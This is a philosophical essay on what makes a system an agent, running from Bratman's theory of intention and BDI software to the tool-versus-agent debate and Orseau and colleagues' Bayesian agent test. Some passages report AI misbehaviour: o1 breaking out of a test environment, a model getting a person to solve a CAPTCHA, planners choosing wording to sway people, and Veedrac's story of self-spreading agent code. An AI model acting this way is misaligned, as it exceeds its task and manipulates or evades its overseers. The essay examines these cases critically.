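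She also tends not to reconsider her decision. She does not reopen it on Tuesday because it is raining, though she would if her sister fell ill. Her intention then leads her to reason about means. She has to decide how to travel and, once she has settled on the train, which one to take. Finally, the intention rules out conflicting options, so she can turn down the dinner invitation without weighing it against the visit. Bratman thought that people need such states because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with one another and with their own future selves.

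These roles also separate what people intend from what they merely expect. Bratman compared two wartime bombers. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy by killing the children. The other bombs a munitions factory and knows that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. If a planned troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, the first bomber has a reason to oppose the movement, since the evacuation would defeat his plan, while the second does not. The two might feel the same horror, so the difference in intention lies in how they reason.

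The robot arm, which restarts its search after every movement, lacks most of this. It settles only the next movement, so it has no later choices that could resist reconsideration or rule out other options. It looks for means to its goal, but it never adopts part of a plan and then works out the rest. If two routes round an obstacle are almost equally good, it may start left, find the right slightly better, and turn back, wasting time that an agent committed to one route would have saved.

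An intention resists reconsideration but does not rule it out, and the arm has no way to reconsider its goal picture. The nearest thing to a plan in Bratman's sense was the researchers' own sequence of three pictures for moving the cup, so any intention in the laboratory was theirs.

Computer scientists set out to supply what such planners lack. Bratman himself published a design with David Israel and Martha Pollack in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). In it, a filter discards any option that conflicts with the program's existing plans, unless the option looks important enough to justify reconsidering them. The belief-desire-intention software of the 1990s turned similar ideas into working systems. *BDI Agents* (1995), by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, describes one that helped manage air traffic at Sydney airport. A program of this type stores facts about its surroundings,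 a set of goals, and a library of plans written by programmers. When it adopts a plan, it keeps the plan as an intention until the plan succeeds or the program has grounds to drop it. If a step in the plan sets a further goal, the program looks in the library for a way to achieve it.

Such software therefore settled questions, resisted reconsideration and, in a limited way, looked for means. The programmers had already done much of the reasoning about means when they wrote the library, just as the makers of a table-driven robot would have done its planning. In practice, programmers were also largely responsible for making sure that a program's intentions did not conflict.

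Commitment to a plan is not always an advantage. David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes while holes appear and vanish. A "bold" version finished its whole plan before replanning, and a "cautious" version reconsidered after every step. The bold version did better when the world changed slowly, because it spent less time planning, and the cautious version did better when the world changed fast. A planner with unlimited computing time would lose little by replanning at every step, so it could be very good at reaching goals while having almost nothing that Bratman would call an intention.

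On Bratman's account, the simulated party planner in Smallville has more of an intention than the physical robot arm does. The program stores each day's plan in the character's memory, where it shapes what the character does until some event leads to a revision. The comparison does not depend on whether the character or the arm is conscious.

### Reasons, dimensions and unity of purpose

Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023) that some systems trained by reinforcement learning act for reasons. His argument, which Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, reports and criticises, starts from the fact that such training rewards the total over a whole series of actions. A system can therefore learn to fetch a key that earns nothing in itself because the key later opens a door to a reward. A "model-based" system also stores what each action would lead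 to separately from how good each result would be, and combines the two when it chooses:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* an action and *s′* a situation that might follow. *P* is the probability that it follows, *R* the immediate reward and *V* the value of the new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Butlin argues that, given the goal, the fact that the key opens the door counts in favour of fetching it. The system represents this fact and acts on it, which he considers acting for a reason.

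A simpler system stores only a score for each action, which is more like a habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981) found a way to tell the two apart. They taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets sickening while the rats were away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed less. If pressing had been only a habit, it would have continued, so these rats had connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their new value.

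Dung objects that Butlin's condition is too easy to meet. When you reach for a cup, your brain compares possible movements by their likely results, but you can't reflect on these calculations or experience them, and they are not your reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs, meaning states it can combine flexibly and adjust to evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Reflection in people is usually conscious, but Dung defines it as representing one's reasons as reasons, without requiring consciousness.

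The proposed condition may be too hard to meet, and he leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in other ways. *Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) describes a cat that stalks a pigeon, sees a dog and retreats. The cat does not judge that the dog is a reason to retreat, or that crossing its path would be a mistake. O'Brien still sees grounds for keeping the cat in the same broad category as a child who leaves an apple alone because it belongs to her friend.

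Reflection on reasons is part of what Dung calls intentionality, one of five dimensions along which he thinks agency varies. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy (acting without being prompted, and learning), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help) and planning. The robot arm does well on goal-directedness, since it chose movements by their predicted results, and fairly well on efficacy. It does badly on autonomy, because it waited for a person to give it a picture, and on planning, because it looked only one movement ahead and people chose its intermediate goals. Dung finds that a language model without additions lacks autonomy and efficacy, since it waits for a prompt and only produces text. So one system can be more of an agent than another on some dimensions and less on others.

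None of the five dimensions mentions consciousness. Dung leaves it out because it is so hard to detect that including it would make every judgement about agency equally uncertain, and because a separate concept of agency can explain differences between systems that consciousness does not explain. These are good reasons to define a useful concept this way, but they do not show that something without consciousness could score highly on all five dimensions. Dung accepts that this is an open question.

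Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that accounts of agency based on inner representations should also require some coherence among a system's goals. The intentional stance already requires this, because an observer can only use it to find goals in coherent behaviour. If goals are real states inside a system, nothing guarantees that they fit together. The system might calculate perfectly how to reach each goal and still undo with one action what it had achieved with another. Shea summarises the argument in *Representation and Agency* with the example of someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends, and who has to trade the two off in a fairly stable way to achieve either. Shea therefore considers a system more of an agent if it has better mechanisms for keeping its goals consistent. This has to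 be a matter of degree, since people are often inconsistent too.

The robot arm easily passes the test of unity of purpose because it has one goal at a time. When a language model writes both sides of a quarrel in a story, its words serve opposing goals. If those goals belong to anyone, each character may have unity of purpose, but the simulator, considered as the owner of both sets of goals, does not.

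### Firms as agents

Companies are the most familiar example of agents that apparently have no feelings of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group cannot always get these states by majority vote. Suppose that three directors agree to buy a machine only if it is both safe and affordable. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only safe, and one thinks it is only affordable. A majority then votes that the machine is safe and a majority votes that it is affordable, but a majority also votes against buying it.

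| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's view is consistent. To act coherently, the board needs a rule, such as voting on safety and cost and letting those votes decide the purchase. The company then buys the machine although two of its three directors think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not simply the sum of its members' attitudes. The board's rule is also a mechanism for unity of purpose in Shea's sense.

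Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that firms really have beliefs. They compare a firm to a marionette, whose movements can be arbitrarily complex but always depend on what the puppeteer thinks about them. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of the lawyer's own beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. They therefore suggest that a thing has mental states only if its behaviour can be explained without citing other people's thoughts about that behaviour. List and Pettit could answer that the rule a board follows explains a purchase better than any one director's opinion does. But the directors must still think of themselves as acting for the company, so the firm still fails the test. Anyone who accepts the test has to explain why such thoughts disqualify the firm, when nobody thinks a person lacks mental states because neurons cause everything the person does.

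The test has the odd implication that the case for minds in simulated characters is stronger when the simulator has less of a mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use it to deny beliefs to the characters in a novel, because the novelist decides what each will do by thinking about what such a person would do. The test likewise rules out beliefs in a language model's characters if the model has thoughts about them, but not if the model has no thoughts at all.

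Even if firms are agents, they are not evidence that a system with no conscious parts can be an agent, because a firm's staff are conscious and its decisions depend on their thinking.

### Searle's connection principle

John Searle thought that this kind of dependence holds for all mental states. In *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990), he argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, which he called the connection principle. A system that could never be conscious would therefore have no beliefs or intentions. We could only describe it as if it had them, as Searle did when he called his lawn thirsty.

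Searle's argument begins with the fact that people think of things under particular aspects. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, if he has never heard that they are the same. Searle claimed that no facts about the man's behaviour or neurons could settle which he wants, since whatever gets him one also gets him the other. In Searle's view, only the way the matter seems to the man in consciousness can settle it. During dreamless sleep, the man has only a brain that could produce that conscious thought, and Searle held that this capacity is why his desire still counts as mental.

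A critic can reply that more of the man's behaviour would distinguish the two desires. If he is offered two bottles, one labelled "water" and the other "H₂O", he will reach for the first. A Smallville character with the word "water" in its file might do the same. Searle would answer that words in a file mean something only to the people who read them. But then his argument no longer rests on aspects, and depends instead on his separate claim that nothing in a computer has meaning of its own. The principle also creates a problem for the study of human minds. Linguists explain speech by rules of grammar that speakers cannot bring to consciousness, and Searle had to say that these are not mental rules, just brain processes that behave as if they followed rules.

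### Life and goals of one's own

Other critics of machine agency require an agent to be alive or to set its own goals, neither of which is the same as being conscious. Enactivists, who explain the mind through a living body's interaction with its surroundings, hold that an organism has goals because it must keep itself in existence. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) use this idea in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* to argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency. A bacterium continually adjusts to its environment to survive, whereas an AI system, they argue, only optimises objectives that its designers fixed in advance, so the system's goal-directedness is more apparent than real. Their argument does not rest on consciousness, since they think bacteria act without it and leave room for a future machine that has basic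 agency but feels nothing.

Dennett's point about natural selection applies here too, because the bacterium did not choose its goal either. *E. coli* swims in a straight line, tumbles into a new direction, and tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising. It inherited this rule, just as a trained network got its parameters from training. A defender can say that the bacterium's goal is still its own in a way that a robot's is not, because the bacterium dies if it fails, whereas a robot arm is unharmed if it drops a cup. This difference is real, but it concerns what is at stake for the system. Someone who thinks agency is the capacity to choose actions by their results can accept the difference and still call the arm an agent.

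Formosa and colleagues also say that systems such as ChatGPT cannot learn from experience as it happens. This fairly describes a language model whose parameters stay fixed during use. It fits the Smallville characters less well, since they record what happens to them and change their plans, even though the underlying model does not change.

O'Brien suggests that an intentional agent needs some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it, including the ability to suppress them. This is a weaker requirement than choosing its goals freely. She imagines a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80% chance of suppressing a built-in desire and a 20% chance of acting on it. Its designer no longer determines what it does, but it is not clear that the computer controls the outcome, because chance can make a system's behaviour independent of its designer without giving the system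 any more control. The same doubt applies to a language model, which draws each token at random from its own probabilities.

### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Most philosophers who write on the subject tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider a second possible basis, robust agency, which is the pursuit of goals through states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps together with the ability to reflect on them. Shea connects robust agency with real internal representations rather than a mere pattern of behaviour, and on that reading Block's lookup table would not have it. Long, Sebo and colleagues do not claim that agency alone is enough for moral status, or that any existing system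 has it, but they argue that the chance is large enough for AI companies to start preparing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that some existing systems may have wellbeing, which means that things can go better or worse for them. On one leading theory, someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If the party planner in Smallville desires a successful party, then a party that nobody attended would be bad for the character, with its file of memories, rather than for the language model, which also writes the lines of all the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to be an agent at all.

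One objection is that nothing matters to a system without feelings. If its goal, stored as text in a file, were to host a party and no one came, the goal would go unmet but nobody would be disappointed. Formosa and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They hold that only conscious beings can be owed moral consideration, and they suggest that a future machine might be able to act on moral requirements without being owed such consideration itself.

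*AI Wellbeing* offers several replies. One is that people's lives can go better or worse in ways they never experience, as when someone's project succeeds while they are asleep. Another concerns a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience, and is then given a single unchanging experience of a plain white field. If its achievements did not benefit it before, it is hard to see why they would afterward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a being with desires does not also have to be conscious to benefit when those desires are satisfied.

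A critic can accept the point about the white field but object that it adds the wrong experience. The being still does not seem to care about what it achieves, or to feel anything when it succeeds or fails. The sleeper does not answer this objection either, since a sleeper wakes up and has cared about the project all along. Dung describes an account of care without feeling, on which a system cares about its interests if it reflects on them and endorses them. The party planner's program prompts the language model to generalise about the character's values, and stores the answers. The two sides still disagree about whether this kind of endorsement would make an empty party matter to the character or would only add to the text stored about it.

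## Planners that report a plan and planners that carry it out

The robot arm in the first section chooses a movement and then makes it. A route planner on a phone chooses a route and shows it to a driver, who may ignore it. Both programs compare possible actions by their predicted results. Someone who calls the arm's program an agent and the phone's program a mere tool must think that a planner has to carry out its plan to count as an agent.

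### A shortest-path search by hand

Suppose a driver wants to get from home to the station, and the planner stores these travel times:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Home–mill | 4 |
| Home–farm | 5 |
| Home–bridge | 7 |
| Mill–bridge | 2 |
| Mill–church | 9 |
| Bridge–church | 3 |
| Bridge–station | 8 |
| Church–station | 4 |

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised a method for this problem in 1956. For each place, the program keeps the shortest time from home it has found so far. It takes the place with the smallest time, treats that time as final, and checks whether driving on from there gives any neighbouring place a shorter time than before. Then it does the same for the place with the next smallest time.

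| Place made final | Mill | Farm | Bridge | Church | Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (0) | 4 | 5 | 7 | – | – |
| Mill (4) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 13 | – |
| Farm (5) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 13 | – |
| Bridge (6) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Church (9) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Station (13) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

The time to the bridge drops from 7 to 6 once the program finds the road past the mill, and the time to the station drops from 14 to 13 once it finds the road past the church. The program also records which neighbour gave each place its best time. Tracing these records back from the station gives the route from home through the mill, bridge and church to the station. The program can safely treat the smallest time as final because any other route to that place would first have to pass through somewhere at least as far from home, and no road takes negative time.

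The destination appears in only one line of this program, which stops the search once the quickest time to that station has been found. Without that line, the program would list the quickest time to every place on the map. A different line makes the journeys short by picking the smallest number. Nothing in the program specifies that the numbers are minutes, and if someone entered tolls instead, it would find the cheapest route. So the "goal" consists of a place name, a comparison, and a set of numbers whose meaning people supply.

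The destination does more work in A\*, a faster method that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. A\* ranks each place *n* by

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where *g* is the time from home so far and *h* is an estimate of the time still to go, such as the straight-line distance at top speed. Suppose the estimates are 14 minutes from the farm, 8 from the mill, 6 from the bridge and 4 from the church. The farm then scores 5 + 14 = 19. A\* finds the 13-minute route before it gets round to the farm, so it never searches onward from there. The three men developed A\* for Shakey, a mobile robot that was meant to plan its own actions. The same kind of search can therefore serve a machine that moves or a program that only draws a line on a map.

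### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then take that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky held that Google Maps has no utility it seeks to maximise, meaning no overall score for how things turn out that drives everything it does, and so has no reason to trick anyone.

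He accepted that someone could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as to any behaviour. But the fit can be as empty as the lectern's "desire" to stay where it is. A function that assigns one to whatever the program displays and zero to everything else would fit a program full of errors just as well.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought it a category error to say that the tool wants something, because neither of its steps, alone or combined, is an instruction to maximise anything. He also expected general AI to work as a tool by default, since programmers can usually separate the two steps.

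The search on the road map minimises only a figure in its own table. If the driver reads the route and stays home, the search has no effect on actual journey time, and the program, having displayed the route, does nothing in response. This supports Karnofsky's claim about the complete package, but not about every possible version of the second step, which is where his critics challenged him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), writing for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that a planner and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Both need a model of the world, a way to predict the results of actions, and a way to find good actions without trying every one. Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops over every possible action, but real planners take shortcuts. Yudkowsky's example was weighted A\*, which multiplies *h*, the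 estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, by a number greater than one.

Doubling *h* on the road map shows what he meant. The bridge, reached directly from home, now scores 7 + 12 = 19, and the mill scores 4 + 16 = 20, so the program continues from the bridge first. It reaches the station in 15 minutes and stops without trying the road past the mill. The method guarantees only that the route takes no more than twice as long as the best one. Anyone who knew the program's goal but not that it doubled *h* would have predicted the 13-minute route.

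Yudkowsky also argued that reporting a plan is harder than it sounds. A driver can check a route at a glance, but if a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody may be able to verify the reasons. Its makers will want it to choose explanations that people understand. The planner is then choosing what to tell people by how it will affect their beliefs, which is a way of acting on them. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that death is near and certain, the patient commits suicide, and the planner scores this as a cure at no cost.

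A participant in the thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* argued that a program already has an agent's design if it picks the presentation of its answer to make the answer come true. A tool would choose its answer by one standard and the presentation by another. Google Maps meets this condition, since it draws the route the same way whatever the driver is likely to do. The condition is useful, but it moves the boundary between tools and agents, because a program that only talks can fail to be a tool if it chooses its words for their effect on the listener.

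### The pressure to act

Karnofsky thought that most software works like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the user to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval. People tend to overlook the many programs that work this way because the ones that require a decision are easier to notice.

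Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives an economic reason for letting a planner carry out its plans rather than only report them. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. The person's contribution may also stop being helpful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. People may also want the plan carried out for them, as drivers who use Google Maps want to reach their destination, preferably without driving.

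Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to learn from, or how long to work on a question, can learn more from less. An agent can also choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool as long as it can learn when acting doesn't help. This argument for greater intelligence depends on a very broad sense of "action" that includes choices inside a computation, so that A\* acts whenever it picks the next place to examine. Tools in Karnofsky's sense can make these choices too. The benefits of choosing what to compute therefore don't show that a planner would find better routes if it could also steer the car.

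Google Maps already affects traffic, even though it only recommends routes and doesn't drive the cars. Many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic and so alters the next routes it recommends. Gwern calls the drivers "appendages" of the tool and notes that, by finding the best route for each driver separately, it can make traffic in an area worse for everyone. But if the program scores each route only by that driver's travel time, it isn't steering the city's traffic towards a goal, however much it changes that traffic.

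### The dispute after agents became products

By 2026, engineers commonly defined an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop (see the first section). *Agent Safety is a Box*, by the Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker (2026), uses the same definition.

Yudkowsky and Gwern predicted what people would build more accurately than Karnofsky did. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. In 2012, several people told Karnofsky that anyone who could build a powerful tool could easily turn it into an agent, and that somebody would.

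Karnofsky was nevertheless right that producing a plan and carrying it out can be separated. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands in a loop, depending largely on the surrounding program and what that program is allowed to do. Much of the general ability also appeared first in tools. Base models could answer questions on many subjects before anyone could get them to carry out long tasks reliably. Someone who believed that general intelligence requires acting in the world would not have expected that. But because the steps are separable, adding the second takes little extra work, which undermines Karnofsky's expectation that tools would remain the normal case.

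Presentation has been harder to keep separate. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards wording that pleases the rater as well as correct content. This is a mild version of what Yudkowsky described, and it can occur in a chatbot that only produces text.

*Aren’t AIs just tools?* makes a stronger claim, that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that worked out how to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) for it. Both models found ways to pursue a goal that nobody had laid out for them, but people had given them the task and some means of acting on it. Neither case shows that a model without these would try to obtain them.

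### Selection and control

The planner compares many routes before anyone drives, whereas a driver makes only one journey. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a general distinction of this kind. A selection process can try any of a range of options, gets a score for each, and outputs one at the end. Trying a bad option only wastes time. A control process follows a single course of events, using sensor data along the way, and each choice affects which choices remain. To judge how well it did, an observer has to consider what would have happened if it had acted differently.

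The route planner is a selection process, since it could consider going to the farm without anyone driving there. A thermostat is a control process with no selection in it, since it compares no alternatives. A self-driving car is a control process, since it has only one path through the traffic, but it may use selection to pick its route and manoeuvres. Demski makes the same point about chess programs, which search through many moves on a board in memory to make one on the real board. He considers a controller with a search inside it clearly "agent-like", but suspects that things become agent-like before that stage.

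The two also succeed by different standards. A search succeeds if it finds the best route on its map, even if the map is out of date. If the bridge closed this morning, the 13-minute route is still the best on the planner's map, so the search has succeeded. But the car is stuck at the barrier, and it has failed as a controller unless it finds another way round.

Demski suggests that the distinction may classify ways of analysing objects rather than the objects themselves, because one can judge a search by how its single output performs in the world, or look inside a controller for parts that correspond to beliefs and plans. The road map example supports this view. While A\* is running, it is also a controller, because it can't take back the time it spends examining a place and has to decide where to look next. The more useful description depends on whether the question is about the route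 or about how the search runs.

### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. This definition does not separate the optimiser from the thing it optimises. For example, builders with a blueprint, their bricks and the site together form an optimising system. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies, though only weakly, because any barrier will stop it.

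One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still ends up at the square root of two.

Dijkstra's method lacks this property. Suppose somebody changes the bridge's time from 6 to 20 after the program has made the mill's time final. The program never goes back to the mill, so it never corrects the number. It makes the church final at 13, reaches the station from there, and reports a route that takes 17 minutes. Although Dijkstra's method is a textbook method of optimisation, it is a poor example of an optimising system on Flint's definition because it does not recover from this small disturbance.

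The car, its driver and a phone that recalculates together make a much better candidate for an agent. If the driver takes a wrong turn and ends up at the farm, the phone finds a new route, and the car still gets to the station. Recalculating also removes the corrupted number, because each search starts from scratch.

Flint measures such systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another street but not if someone scrambles critical parts of its memory. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, such as a robot and the vase it moves. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. The phone, the driver and the car are highly retargetable, since typing "church" instead of "station"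 redirects all three. No comparably small change would make the ball roll to the top of the valley. Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

He does not treat every optimising system as an agent. A tree, for example, is an optimising system that grows towards its full size and recovers when someone cuts off a branch, but he does not think it has goal-directed agency. He thinks we look for a central mind with intentions because we believe we have one ourselves. He also warns that asking which part of a system does the optimising may have no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This warning fairly applies to the driver and the phone. The driver chose the destination and turns the wheel, the phone picks the roads, and the car would reach the station less reliably if either were missing.

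### Ngo's six properties

The AI researcher Richard Ngo starts from the opposite end, with the kind of thinking a system does. He distinguishes what people designed a system to do well at from any goals of its own, and lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed. Each is a matter of degree, and he does not claim that the list is complete. His comment on satellite navigation is brief: it is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it redirects people according to congestion, and may have slight traces of the other properties. Applying his definitions one at a time gives roughly these results:

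| Property | What it involves | Route planner on a phone | Self-driving car with the same planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | Almost none: it tracks the phone's position but not its own effect on traffic | Some: it predicts how its movements will change its surroundings |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | Yes, but only routes | Yes, routes and manoeuvres |
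| Consequentialism | Choosing by the value of outcomes | Limited to travel time | Limited to travel time, safety and comfort |
| Scale | Sensitivity to distant and long-term effects | One journey | One journey |
| Coherence | Being unified behind the plan it judges best | High, because it has nothing else to pursue | High if the steering follows the route |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | Moderate if it receives traffic reports | High |

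Connecting the planner to a car improves its self-awareness and flexibility, but does much less for planning, consequentialism and scale, which depend mainly on how the system compares options. A planner for national energy policy that only printed its recommendations could score higher on those three than any planner that drives a car. On Ngo's list, a program that never acts can therefore be much more of an agent than one that acts all day.

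### A plan that is itself an agent

The route planner can only output a sequence of roads, but a language model can output a computer program, and a program can act. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tells a story about a language model that predicts text, has no memory between uses and wants nothing. Someone asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each one, and runs all the code.

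That short program has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, so it is a simple agent by most engineers' definitions. The model only had to produce a good answer to write it, with no need for a hidden wish to become an agent, because for many tasks a good answer is to set an agent to work. *Tools want to become agents* makes a similar argument about planners, that the best plan makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself.

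The person in the story reads the program and does not run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if they had run it, with copies of the program rewriting and organising one another until they become dangerous. Each step depends on the model writing code that works in conditions it has never met. Even without this scenario, a system that has no goal for what its output does may produce output that pursues a goal once somebody runs it. Karnofsky's separation therefore protects people only as long as they can tell what they are about to carry out, which is much harder with a long program than with a list of roads.

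### Whether the loop makes the agent

Suppose an engineer connects the route planner to a car's steering and brakes. One view is that this creates an agent. On its own, the planner computes a line on a map, which would be the same whether or not anyone drove it. Once the planner receives the car's position, compares it with the route and corrects the steering, the car moves towards the station and adjusts to obstacles. A thermostat has this kind of feedback without any search, so the feedback does not come from the planner's search.

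Someone who thinks the loop only reveals an agent can reply that the loop contains no knowledge of the roads. If it were connected to a program that picks turns at random, the car would wander. Whatever chose the bridge rather than the farm as a way to the station was already in the planner. A chess master who calls out her moves for someone else to make is still the one playing. A driver who obeys every instruction from the phone is already doing the motors' job, so replacing her with them changes little about where the car goes.

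If the chess master's assistant puts a piece on the wrong square, she will object or play on from the new position. A phone that recalculates after a wrong turn does something similar, but one that shows a route once and stops does not. This suggests that the important distinction is between a system that chooses once and one that keeps choosing in light of what has happened, rather than between reporting a plan and executing it. It doesn't matter whether motors or an obedient driver turn the wheel. Feedback makes the behaviour of the whole loop goal-directed, and search determines how well the loop reaches its goal. On any account of agency that requires only this kind of goal-directed behaviour, the phone and its driver together were already an agent before the engineer arrived. An account that requires intention in Bratman's sense would still exclude a self-driving car that, like the robot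 arm, replanned from scratch at every step.

Language models fit the first view better than the route planner does. The route planner has a destination before anyone connects it to a car. In a typical coding agent, the surrounding program gives the model its task as text at every step, and without that text the model would have no record of the task. The program therefore maintains the goal as well as carrying out the actions, unless training has already given the model aims of its own.

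## Measuring agency by how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett held that a system is an agent if treating it as one helps people predict what it does, but he gave no way to calculate how much it helps. Several researchers have since tried to calculate this. They propose a goal, work out how something pursuing it would probably behave, and check whether this predicts the system's behaviour better than a description that mentions no goal.

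The comparison with a rival is essential because some goal fits any system, even Dennett's lectern. For any deterministic behaviour, McGregor and colleagues construct an imaginary task at which that behaviour is the single best strategy. The task is to do exactly what the system already does, and any departure makes success impossible. Judged by such a task, a clock is a perfect agent. Anyone who wants to detect agents from their behaviour has to exclude goals of this kind or give them little weight.

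### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take as the rival a rule that maps inputs to outputs. A device description states the output directly, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description states what the system is trying to achieve and leaves the observer to work out the best action. Both give a probability to the behaviour that the observer actually saw, so Bayes' rule can compare them. If the observer starts with even odds, then

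$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

The device probability is an average over many possible rules. The agent probability is an average over possible goals and possible rates of failing to take the best action, so a system that makes mistakes can still count as an agent.

A falling stone fails this test because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is borderline because its switching rule is as simple as its goal. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, shows most clearly how this test differs from a test of planning. It contained a network that could choose strong moves without searching ahead. The network's rule is an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. The network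 therefore counts as an agent by this test, although it compares no outcomes. Block's lookup table would pass for the same reason.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter steered the triangle, and a program evaluated its path. Under the device description, the next move could depend only on the last move and the contents of the square ahead, which still allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. Under the agent description, the triangle was heading for one of the four balloons. The numbers below are −ln *P*(behaviour), so a lower number means a better prediction.

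| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then went to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

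These verdicts mostly match what an onlooker would think, but the probabilities do not measure how much of an agent something is. The direct path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The wasteful path to the blue balloon gives nearly 98,000 to 1, because it is longer and the blue balloon is harder to reach by accident. In the random case, the test favours the device description by 92% to 8%, yet giving each of the four moves an equal chance every time would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The test compares only two kinds of description, so it can favour one even when both predict the behaviour poorly.

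The change of balloon is more troubling. Orseau and colleagues got the figure of 30.3 by allowing an agent to switch goals on the way. When they allowed only one goal per path, the figure was 92.1 and the test favoured the device description, although the triangle's moves were exactly the same. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that this kind of test assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start. Here, widening the class of agents was enough to reverse the result.

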